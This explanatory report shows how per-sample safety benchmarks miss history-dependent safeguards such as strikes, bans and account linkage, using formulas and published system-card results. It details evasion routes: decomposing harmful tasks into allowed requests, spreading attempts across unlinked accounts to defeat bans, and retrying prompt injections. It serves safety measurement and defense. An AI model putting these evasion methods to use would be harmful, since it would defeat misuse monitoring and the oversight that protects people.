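# Why per-sample safety benchmarks cannot measure defenses that depend on interaction history

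## How per-sample benchmarks and history-dependent safeguards work

AI safety benchmarks are sets of test prompts that developers and researchers use to estimate how often a language model helps with something harmful. Most are per-sample benchmarks, in which the tester scores each item separately, carries nothing over to the next, and averages the results. Companies that run AI services also use safeguards that depend on what a user has done before, such as rate limits, account monitoring, warnings, bans and referrals to the police.

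Per-sample benchmarks do not measure the effect of history-dependent safeguards. Suppose a tester sends a model 400 harmful prompts, each in a fresh context, and the model gives harmful help on 20 of them, or 5%. Now suppose one account sends the same 400 prompts to a live service that recognises such prompts and bans an account after the fifth. Only five prompts reach the model, so the expected number of harmful answers is 0.25. If the same person opens 80 accounts and sends five prompts from each, the expected number goes back to 20, but the benchmark score is 5% in every case.

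### The parts of a per-sample benchmark

A per-sample benchmark consists of a prompt set, a fresh context for each prompt, a judge and an average. A recent example is the single-turn test in Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Each item in the test is one prompt and one response, and the test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The score is the share of harmful prompts for which the model's response did not facilitate the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% when testers reached it directly and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions. A second prompt set contains sensitive but acceptable requests in the same areas. Fable 5.1 refused none of these when reached directly and 0.34% on claude.ai.

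Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, which it says include real-time probes and offline monitoring and investigation. The percentages therefore apply only to the model and its system prompt.

Because each item runs in a fresh context, the model has no memory of the others. For its June 2026 system card on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran 122 coding-agent prompts ten times each, for 1,220 tests. The tenth run of a prompt starts from the same blank state as the first, so the repeats reduce noise in the score but do not simulate a user who has tried ten times. An item can also be a whole conversation, in which case the context resets between conversations.

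The judge decides whether a response counts as harmful, and the choice of judge can change the score considerably. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 300 prompts, 30 in each of ten harm categories, and a keyword detector. A response counts as a successful attack if it contains none of about 30 stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", so a useless answer can count as a success. *ReSI* (2026) uses a second language model, which scores each request and response together from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as a successful attack, so a response that scores 4 counts as safe. Anthropic calls its own grading deliberately conservative because a response can fail even if the model refuses the explicit request but then adds related procedural detail. Luo and Han (2026) compare 19 jailbreak attacks (prompts that get a model around its safety measures) and 15 defenses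 in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They note that keyword judges are often wrong and that language-model judges still produce both false positives and false negatives.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both from 2024, gave researchers shared sets of harmful requests and shared ways to grade the answers. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes a StrongREJECT section alongside its single-turn tests. Some of this material has become less useful with age. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tried a simple template jailbreak on HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks, and most models, including weak ones, scored above 80%. HarmBench's judge is still in use, and Luo and Han pair it with a newer set of 100 malicious goals.

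The design spread because it takes few resources and its results are repeatable and comparable. A run needs a list of prompts, access to a model and a judge, but no users, accounts or waiting. Since no item affects another, testers can run them in any order or all at once. They can fix the judge's settings so that another group gets nearly the same scores, and they can compare several models in one table because each received the same prompts. Bans would disrupt this kind of testing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. The developer leaves bans out of the main test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and produce more volatile results.

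Per-sample benchmarks suit stateless safeguards, which judge only the current request. An input guard screens a prompt, and an output guard screens a prompt together with its response. If neither uses earlier interactions, testing one pair at a time gives it all the information it would have in deployment. A history-dependent safeguard, which papers often call stateful, also uses earlier interactions to make its decision, but a per-sample benchmark provides none because it runs each sample in a fresh context.

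### One log at five levels

A service can analyze its traffic at several levels. A request is one message or call to the model. A session is one conversation or agent run with its own context. An account is the identity under which the service records a user's sessions. An actor is the person or group behind one or more accounts. A campaign is all the requests an actor makes towards one goal, across any number of sessions and accounts.

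The invented log below contains eight requests from two actors. Actor P is pursuing one harmful goal, and actor Q is an ordinary user. A stateless filter checks each request.

| Request | Session | Account | Actor | Part of P's campaign | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | P | Yes | Allow |
| 2 | 1 | A | P | Yes | Block |
| 3 | 2 | A | P | Yes | Allow |
| 4 | 3 | B | P | Yes | Allow |
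| 5 | 3 | B | P | Yes | Block |
| 6 | 4 | C | Q | No | Allow |
| 7 | 4 | C | Q | No | Allow |
| 8 | 5 | C | Q | No | Block |

The filter blocked two of P's five requests and one of Q's three. Three of the five sessions contain a block. Accounts A, B and C have one block each, so block counts don't distinguish P's two accounts from Q's, and a rule that bans an account at its second block bans nobody. Counted by actor, P has two blocks and Q has one, and the same rule stops P at request 5. To apply the rule to actors, the service needs account linkage, the ability to tell that several accounts belong to one actor.

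The outcome of the campaign depends on whether requests 1, 3 and 4 had already given P enough. Time to detection is the number of steps an attacker completes before a safeguard flags the campaign. Here it is three.

Requests 1, 3 and 4 may have passed because each looked harmless alone. Splitting a harmful task into such requests is called decomposition. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 candidate breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. The threat was limited because six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four needed a second, weaker model to supply the critical steps.

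### What the safeguards store and what triggers them

A rate limit needs the least information. The service counts each account's requests over a period such as a minute or a day, and delays or refuses further requests once the count passes a cap. The limit doesn't depend on what the requests contain, so it also slows harmless users who send many of them.

Strike counts depend on content. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose classifiers check every request and response, block harmful material immediately, and log the incident. The blocking is stateless, but the log builds up a history. If a user repeatedly makes suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account. If the user continues, the developer issues a warning and then a ban. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to open a new account. OpenAI's listed enforcement actions include similar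 measures, such as warnings and restricting or terminating access.

Even demanding tests can leave out the strikes. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to a safeguarded model. It learns when the safeguards block it, and it can rewind to an earlier state and try something else. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card discusses attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. There, Anthropic acknowledges that real attackers typically don't get so many tries, since "repeated attempts increase the chance of detection".

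Brown and colleagues built a per-account monitor that uses a classifier to score each prompt for harmfulness and stores up to 30 of the account's most suspicious prompts in a buffer. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the buffer and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the service denies the user's later requests. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest ones, because enough harmless prompts would push the harmful ones out of a buffer of recent prompts. The scheme assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's queries to one stable identity.

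Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. This is in effect a replay test, which feeds a safeguard a fixed, recorded series of requests, so the user cannot react to the safeguard.

Monitoring across accounts also uses information that might connect one account to another, such as payment details, devices or similar wording. It responds to patterns that appear only when the service reads several accounts together, like the two blocks on accounts A and B in the log. A false link can lead the service to punish one person for a stranger's requests.

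Other safeguards keep information from one conversation to the next, such as a short summary of an earlier conversation, as in OpenAI's safety summaries, or a risk rating on the account. This information matters when a later request would look ordinary without it. OpenAI reports that it improved its safeguards' handling of context across conversations for its Astra model, and that it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively. It also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. That score is calculated per request, and OpenAI credits the gain to new training techniques, so measuring the effect of the account-level measures would require a different metric.

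Escalation is any step from a lighter response to a heavier one, and the heaviest steps involve people. The service stores flagged material with the incident history, and it usually escalates because an incident is severe, because incidents have accumulated, or both. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a human reviews sufficiently egregious incidents and reports the user to the authorities. OpenAI states that its team may review flagged content to decide how to respond, and the company also refers some cases to the police. A referral can take effect entirely outside the service, even if the user never sends another request.

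### Rates and their units

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of campaigns, that obtain the harmful result. Luo and Han show how much the choice of unit matters. Let *D* be the set of malicious goals, let *N* be the number of attempts at each, and let *I* equal 1 when the judge counts attempt *n* at goal *d* as a success and 0 otherwise. The rate per attempt is

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d}\sum_{n} I(Q_{d,n})$$

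and the rate per goal, which counts a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds, is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_{n} I(Q_{d,n}).$$

If a benchmark includes five attempts at each of ten goals, and exactly one attempt per goal succeeds, the success rate is 20% per attempt and 100% per goal. Neither formula accounts for a service that bans accounts. If each goal is a campaign from its own account, and the service bans an account after two failed attempts, only campaigns that succeed on the first or second attempt get through. With the successes spread evenly over the five positions, that is four of the ten campaigns, or 40%. Luo and Han allow between 5 and 80 queries per goal, depending on the type of attack, and explain the budget partly by the risk of detection. But a fixed budget is the same for an attacker whose requests look innocent as for one whose requests stand out.

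The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests, sessions or accounts that a safeguard flags or blocks. Anthropic explains the wide safety margin it chose for Claude Fable 5 in terms of prompts. A wider margin blocks more benign prompts in exchange for more confidence about harmful ones. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), uses sessions instead and reports that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of them on average. That figure includes correct triggers, so it is not a false-positive rate.

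Converting an error rate between requests, sessions and accounts requires assumptions about how people use the service. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, independently each time, it will block at least one request in about 9.5% of harmless 20-request sessions and in more than 99% of harmless accounts that send 1,000 requests. A service that banned accounts at the first block would therefore lose most of its regular users.

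The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, and it also depends on the unit. In the log above, it is five in eight by request, three in five by session, two in three by account and one in two by actor. The people who build a test set choose its base rate. For example, the election test in Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card has 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts, a base rate of 50%. Brown and colleagues found that their classifiers' precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell as the harmless share of requests grew.

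When few accounts are harmful, a monitor that does well on a balanced test can still flag mostly harmless accounts. For example, if a monitor flags 90% of harmful accounts and 1% of harmless ones, about 99% of its flags are correct in a test with equal numbers of each. On a service with a million accounts, of which 1,000 are harmful, it flags 900 harmful accounts and 9,990 harmless ones. If every flag led to a ban, the service would ban about eleven harmless accounts for each harmful one.

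## Theory: what a row-by-row score leaves undetermined

A safeguard can be written as a function *d*(*h*, *x*), where *x* is the current request and *h* is the history, which includes the account's earlier requests, the answers to them, and any blocks or warnings. The output is a decision, such as allowing the request, blocking it, holding it for an extra check or closing the account. A stateless safeguard makes the same decision about *x* for every *h*.

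### What the score determines

A per-sample benchmark runs each row (each item in its test set) with an empty history, written ∅. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the rows, and let *Y* equal 1 when the judge counts the result of a row as harmful and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$S(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y\big(d(\varnothing,x_i),\,x_i\big).$$

Suppose two safeguards, *d*₁ and *d*₂, treat every first request alike, so that *d*₁(∅, *x*) = *d*₂(∅, *x*) for all *x*. Each term in the sum is then the same for both, so they get the same score, even if *d*₁ closes an account after one blocked request and *d*₂ never closes any.

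The same reasoning applies to a single safeguard with and without its memory. Let *C*(*d*) be a given attacker's per-campaign success rate against *d*, and let *d*₀ be a version of *d* that ignores history, so that *d*₀(*h*, *x*) = *d*(∅, *x*). The value of using history is *C*(*d*₀) − *C*(*d*). It is positive if bans stop campaigns and zero if no attacker reaches the ban threshold. It can be negative if the safeguard relaxes for accounts with long clean records and attackers exploit this. In all three cases *S*(*d*₀) = *S*(*d*), so the score does not identify the value of history in the statistical sense, because many values fit the same data.

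The score sets a floor on the average success rate of campaigns that open with a benchmark prompt, because the first request faces the same decision as in the benchmark. With a score of 2%, such campaigns from one account would succeed 2% of the time on average if the service closes the account after one block, and 100% of the time if repeated attempts always succeed eventually.

More rows would not narrow this range. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that researchers must first define, including the conditions under which the attacker works. They separate sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulates, from the error of measuring the wrong quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Recruiting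 more patients wouldn't make the figures comparable. Likewise, a benchmark with a million rows would only give a very precise estimate of how a safeguard handles first requests.

A row-by-row score is enough for a stateless safeguard, but some deployed safeguards change with the account's record. OpenAI runs additional safety checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests to its GPT-5.6 models. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky, the company may temporarily run the checks on every request from that account, including requests on unrelated subjects. A question about a holiday itinerary could then take longer to answer than the same question from a new account. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes applying more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate the company's policies and removing the filters after a period of few or no violations.

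The model's own behavior can also depend on history. OpenAI trained Astra to adjust its behavior for users flagged as potentially high-risk, so a benchmark that tests the model alone, without such a flag, measures only how it behaves with unflagged users.

### A five-strike ban

Suppose a service blocks each harmful request with probability 98%, independently of the others, and bans an account after its fifth blocked request. The row-by-row score is a 2% success rate for harmful requests with or without the ban, because the benchmark runs every row as an account's first request.

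An attacker with one account fails only if the service blocks all five attempts, so the chance of success is

$$1-0.98^{5}\approx 9.6\%.$$

With *m* accounts that the service cannot link, the attacker gets up to 5*m* attempts and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^(5*m*). Seven accounts give slightly better than even odds, twenty give 86.7%, and thirty give about 95%. An attacker with an unlimited supply of accounts almost always succeeds.

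The table shows the same calculation for an attacker willing to make 100 attempts in total. If the service links accounts, it adds up their blocks and bans the accounts together.

| Accounts | Success without the ban | Success with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 9.6% |
| 7, unlinked | 86.7% | 50.7% |
| 20, unlinked | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| 20, linked in groups of four | 86.7% | 39.7% |
| 20, all linked | 86.7% | 9.6% |

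The ban reduces the success rate by 77 percentage points for the attacker with one account, but has no effect on the success rate for the attacker with twenty unlinked accounts.

Row scores can also rank two services in the wrong order. Suppose one service has a 2% score and no bans, and another has a 4% score and the five-strike rule. An attacker with one account and 100 attempts succeeds 86.7% of the time against the first service, despite its better score, but only 18.5% of the time against the second.

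The benchmark supplies only the 2% in these calculations. They also depend on the ban rule, including what counts as a strike. If the model quietly declines half of the failed requests and only the other half register as blocks, the attacker can send more requests before the ban, and the success rate from one account rises from 9.6% to 18.1%. The number of accounts, and how many of them the service can link, also affect the result. Finally, the calculations assume that attempts are independent. If 2% of prompts always work and the others never do, the row score is still 2%, but an attacker who picks one prompt at random and resends it from twenty accounts succeeds only 2% of the time.

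A row-by-row score also does not determine how many harmless users lose access. The filter described earlier wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. If strikes never expire, the five-strike rule bans about 0.4% of harmless accounts that send 200 requests and about 56% of those that send 1,000. Fewer would be banned if strikes expired, but a benchmark of harmless prompts does not show how long strikes last.

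### Which account runs the benchmark

Testers could instead run the benchmark through the live service, with its bans and account checks in force. The rows are then no longer separate tests, because each one becomes part of the history for the next. Row *i* measures *d*(*h*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ), where *h*ᵢ contains all earlier rows, so the score depends on row order.

For example, suppose a filter perfectly sorts a test set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and the service bans the account at the fifth block and returns an error for every later request. The false-positive rate per request then depends on the order of the prompts, even though the filter stays the same. If the harmless prompts come first, the rate is 0%. If the harmful prompts come first, the service bans the account before any harmless prompt arrives, and the rate is 100%. A random order gives about 90% on average.

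Real enforcement rules could cause such effects, though less abruptly. For GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email when an organization repeatedly makes high-risk requests. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access. A run that takes an hour might finish before the deadline, while the same rows spread over two weeks might not. Businesses can also give OpenAI a stable identifier for each of their users. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks all later GPT-5 requests under that identifier, and it says it cannot currently reverse the block.

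Two testers with no interaction history could send the same first prompt and get different decisions because they have different types of account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra request-level blocks for organizations whose data the company agrees not to retain. Approved security teams can also get access to more capable cyber models.

Researchers have begun to report blocks of this kind. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with the access an ordinary organization has, without enrolling in OpenAI's programme for security work. Safety messages from the providers appeared in 98 of 9,612 trials and ended 73 of those 98. The researchers kept those trials in the results because any organization with the same access would meet the same blocks. The effect was small, with blocks lowering no agent's success rate by more than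 2.2 percentage points in the unrestricted setting.

All 98 trials came from 16 tasks, which suggests that the content of the tasks triggered the messages. The study is good evidence that results depend on the type of access, but not that they depend on row order. Providers also blocked some runs in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents in company settings. It reports scores with and without those runs, and no model's safety rank changed.

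Blocks can matter more when the prompts are openly unsafe. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025), the service rejected a large portion of the test inputs as policy violations. The testers counted these rejections as safe results and said they were assessing OpenAI's whole API, the interface through which programs reach the model. That is a reasonable description of a combined result, but a count of rejections does not separate those caused by the prompt from those caused by the account's earlier prompts.

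A combined result can also credit the wrong safeguard. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested controllers that developers might add to biology assistants. Two controllers appeared to pass one test, but after separating out the model provider's own behaviour, the paper attributed 55.3 points to the provider, and −4.3 and 0.0 points to the controllers. It concludes that testers should evaluate the whole access path. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing safeguards both separately and in realistic deployment conditions, since a strong safeguard can hide a weak one.

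Exempting a test account from enforcement solves the ordering problem by removing the safeguard. OpenAI runs the disallowed-content tests in its GPT-5.6 system card without system-level safeguards because they are meant to measure the model's underlying behaviour, so the results contain no information about account enforcement.

Outside testers face the same choice. OpenRouter passes requests to many providers' models, and under its *Red Teaming* policy, customers who attack models without approval risk a ban from the whole platform. Approval can prevent their accounts from being flagged. Well before the current rules, *Position: A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that some researchers feared account suspensions or legal reprisals for good-faith safety work.

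Using a new ordinary account for each row would avoid both the exemption and the ordering problem, but every row would again start with an empty history. Shuffling the rows in one account would average over many orders, but the average would still describe an account unlike most real ones, because the benchmark's prompts cover perhaps a dozen unrelated subjects and perhaps half are harmful.

### Writing the history into the row

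A benchmark designer can include history in a row by making the row a pair (*h*, *x*). The test then measures *d*(*h*, *x*) directly. Comparing the result with *d*(∅, *x*) shows whether the history changed the decision, which an ordinary single-prompt row cannot show.

OpenAI used a form of this method before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took de-identified conversations that broadly represented recent traffic to an earlier model, generated a new final response for each with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and labelled the results automatically. The history in each row was realistic because real users had helped produce it. OpenAI says the test covers only the model's behaviour, not the other layers of protection.

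A recorded history is fixed and comes from conversations with a different model. Suppose the old service answered all ten requests in a recorded campaign, and a new safeguard blocks the third. The recording continues with the fourth request as though the user had received an answer, but a real user might reword the third request, open another account or give up. The replay test correctly measures the time to detection for that recording as two completed steps, but it can't measure how often campaigns would succeed against the new safeguard, because the safeguard would change which histories occur.

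Some of the relevant history is in account records rather than conversation text. A five-strike rule depends on the number of strikes on an account, and a linkage system may use payment details or devices. Pasting an old conversation into the model's context changes none of these, so to test these safeguards the designer also has to set the account record, which normally requires the provider's help.

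*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) spreads written attacks over several sessions and scores how well detectors catch them. The scores measure the share of these attack scenarios that a detector caught before the harmful step, and its false-positive rates on two kinds of harmless scenario. The paper does not extend them to rates in production traffic. They are useful measurements of a detector, even though the simulated attacker never learns that the detector exists.

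How much history a test needs depends on the claim. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a privacy incident may involve a single disclosure, so one exchange can be enough to test for it. Testing a claim that a system gradually reassures or steers a user requires histories in which each side's behaviour affects the next exchange. The paper suggests varying the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and the order of disclosures. It supports using synthetic users to explore such patterns, but not as evidence of distress or dependence in people. Similarly, a simulated user can show how a safeguard that uses bans and warnings responds, but measuring how many people a warning deters would require data on real users.

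### Combining row scores by arithmetic

A published row score is not enough for the calculation in the five-strike example. The probability that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* only if every attempt at the goal has the same probability *p* of succeeding. A benchmark score is an average over many different prompts, whose success probabilities can differ.

Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time per attempt for half of all harmful goals and never succeed for the other half. The row score is still 2%. With one account and the five-strike rule, the average success rate is 9.2%, close to the earlier 9.6%. With twenty unlinked accounts, it is 49.2% instead of 86.7%, because opening more accounts doesn't help with the goals for which attacks never succeed.

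Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment. They gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings for how the model picks its words, and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one, while the chance for many others fell. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 39% chance of at least one success in 49 responses, so small differences near zero matter a lot when an attacker can retry.

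Publishing the success rate for each prompt, instead of only the average, would remove part of this problem. The judge's mistakes would remain. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

$$\mathbb{E}(S)=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where *α* is the true success rate per attempt, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly counts as harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. If the judge misses nothing but has an FPR of 1%, a 2% score corresponds to a true rate of about 1%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of success is then about 64%, not 87%. An error of one percentage point in the row score has become an error of 23 points in the campaign estimate.

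The success probability can also change during the campaign. It may rise as the attacker learns from each block which wording to avoid, or fall if the service notices the attempts and patches the weakness. Wang and colleagues argue that attacks relying on unlimited, undisguised queries are unrealistic because the company can patch the model or ban the user. A calculation can include both effects, but somebody has to measure them separately because the row score doesn't capture them.

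### A perfect filter for single requests

If a filter blocks every request that is harmful on its face, history is not needed to defend against those requests. With *p* = 0, the success rate is zero after any number of attempts, so a ban adds no protection.

The difficulty arises when an attacker splits a harmful task into separate requests. The definition in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a harmful task only if the attacker can divide it into requests that a stateless classifier should allow when given each one "in a detached history with neutral account state". In the notation above, "allow" is the correct value of *d*(∅, *x*) for each of these requests. Harmless users request the same information, so interpreting a single request more accurately does not distinguish them from the attacker.

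A stateless filter can still reduce these attacks by blocking some of the shared requests at random, but it then blocks harmless users' requests at the same rate. Suppose a task needs four answers and the attacker cannot retry. If the filter blocks each request independently with probability *b*, the campaign succeeds with probability (1 − *b*)⁴. At *b* = 1%, the limit that Sun and colleagues set for false blocks on such requests, the attacker still succeeds 96% of the time. To halve the success rate, the filter must block about 16% of the matching harmless requests. To cut it to one in ten, it must block about 44%.

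Brown and colleagues go further and call detecting misuse from individual prompts impossible, which is strictly true only when attackers and harmless users send the same requests, as in Sun and colleagues' definition. In Brown and colleagues' own results, a prompt classifier trained on examples of the attack reached an AUC of 0.76 on decomposed requests. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The attacker's prompts in that dataset therefore differed somewhat from the harmless ones, and a better filter could perhaps exploit the difference.

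History can help in that case because the combination of requests may be unusual even when each one is common. A pharmacist may ask for one of the four answers and a student for another, but few harmless accounts ask for all four. History helps only if the service can see the four requests together. Sun and colleagues prove limits on what any monitor can do when an attacker collects the answers through accounts that the service cannot link.

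## Tests that count repeated attempts

The simplest way to extend a per-sample benchmark is to let the attacker try again. Testers make *k* attempts at each harmful goal, for several values of *k*, and report the attack success rate per goal, which is the share of goals reached at least once. Plotting that share against *k* gives an attempt curve, which equals the ordinary benchmark score at *k* = 1.

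### The shape of the curve

If all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the share of goals reached follows the earlier formula,

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 1%, that is 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63.4% after 100. The measured share of goals achieved at least once often rises more slowly. If some goals never succeed, the curve levels off below 100%. Attempts can also be correlated. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt 100 times amounts to one attempt. Even when every goal has some chance of success, the curve stays below the formula if some goals are easier than others, because many successes repeat goals the attacker has already achieved. The curve can rise above the formula if the attacker learns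 from failures and improves the odds of later attempts.

Safeguards with the same single-attempt score can therefore differ greatly at 100 attempts. The four hypothetical safeguards below all score 1% on single attempts.

| How the chance of success varies between goals | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance per attempt | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
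| Chances vary smoothly, with most near zero | 1.0% | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| One goal in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1.0% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| One goal in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The second row uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe probabilities that vary between 0 and 1. With parameters *α* and *β*, the expected share of goals reached is

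$$1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where *B* is the beta function. The row uses *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 9.9. For large *k*, the share of goals not yet reached shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^(−*α*), so here ten times as many attempts reduce it by only about a fifth.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a Beta distribution to a small number of attempts and uses it to predict the success rate over many more. From 100 samples, this method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. This saves testers a lot of sampling, but it assumes that the service would treat attempt 1,000 the same way as the first 100, which isn't true of a service that bans accounts.

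### Curves in recent system cards

Recent system cards report how often prompt injection succeeds after repeated attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark for this, built with AI companies and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 covers 37 scenarios and uses 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after 10 and 1.0% after 15. For Claude Opus 5 the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%, and for Fable 5 they were 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, the rate was 9.2% after 15 attempts.

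Some earlier tests allowed 100 or 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the attack success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reported success rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200 without safeguards, and 57.1% after 200 with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

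Anthropic's September card also compares per-attempt and per-scenario rates in its own product tests. The table shows some of these results next to the simple formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The results shown are all from tests without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
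| Fable 5.1, browser use | 2.64% | 10 | 9.1% | 23.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | 77.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The measured rate is below the rate the formula predicts in every row. In the browser test, 29 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, all in 10 of the 110 scenarios. If the successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one. The coding result is for a deployed combination of models, because a cyber classifier sent most requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered about 95% of them.

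A safeguard can greatly reduce an attacker's success rate per attempt and still fail to stop an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic tested probes that inspect the material an agent reads before the model acts on it. Against a stronger version of Gray Swan's automated attacker, the probes cut the attacker's per-attempt success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but it still succeeded in all 40 scenarios when given 200 attempts at each. Against the earlier attacker, the probes cut the per-attempt rate from 2.68% to 0.39% and the number of scenarios with a success from 27 to 11.

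Figures for repeated attempts are still uncommon. When VentureBeat compared safety documents from four companies, covering releases up to May 2026, only Anthropic's showed how prompt injection success grew with the number of attempts, while OpenAI's gave a single score.

Prompt injection results are also a poor guide to how well account bans work, because the account usually belongs to the victim. If an attacker sends one email to a thousand inboxes, each recipient's account contains only one attempt. Counting blocks per account would not identify the attacker, and a ban would punish the victim. The same calculation for repeated attempts applies to an attacker who uses the service directly, but the results don't show how well account monitoring would work against either kind of attacker.

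### Coverage, distinct attempts and judges

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested attacks and defenses on four open-weight models, making 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench goals for every combination they report. They advise testers to publish coverage, the share of goals reached within a stated number of attempts, alongside the per-attempt rate. On Gemma 2 9B, a self-check defense, which asks the model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts per goal, the attacker had reached 12 goals against the self-check and 10 against the classifier.

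The self-check let through about 20 attempts, spread over 12 goals, while the classifier let through about 440, concentrated in 10. The difference between 12 and 10 goals is too small to rank the two defenses, especially since coverage on Gemma moved from 15 to 8 goals in one repeat of the self-check test. But the result shows that the per-attempt rate can be a poor measure of the risk from a repeat attacker. Another defense, which paraphrases the request and takes a vote, cut per-attempt success by about a third on two models but reduced coverage by only two and four percentage points.

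Testers do not need a separate experiment for each attempt count. Suppose they store *M* responses for each goal *g* in a set *G*, and *s*₍g₎ of those responses are successes. The average share of goals reached by a random selection of *k* responses is exactly

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\left[1-\frac{\binom{M-s_g}{k}}{\binom{M}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that all *k* responses are failures, and it is zero when there are fewer than *k* failures. If one of a goal's 100 stored responses is a success, the bracket is 10% at *k* = 10 and 100% at *k* = 100.

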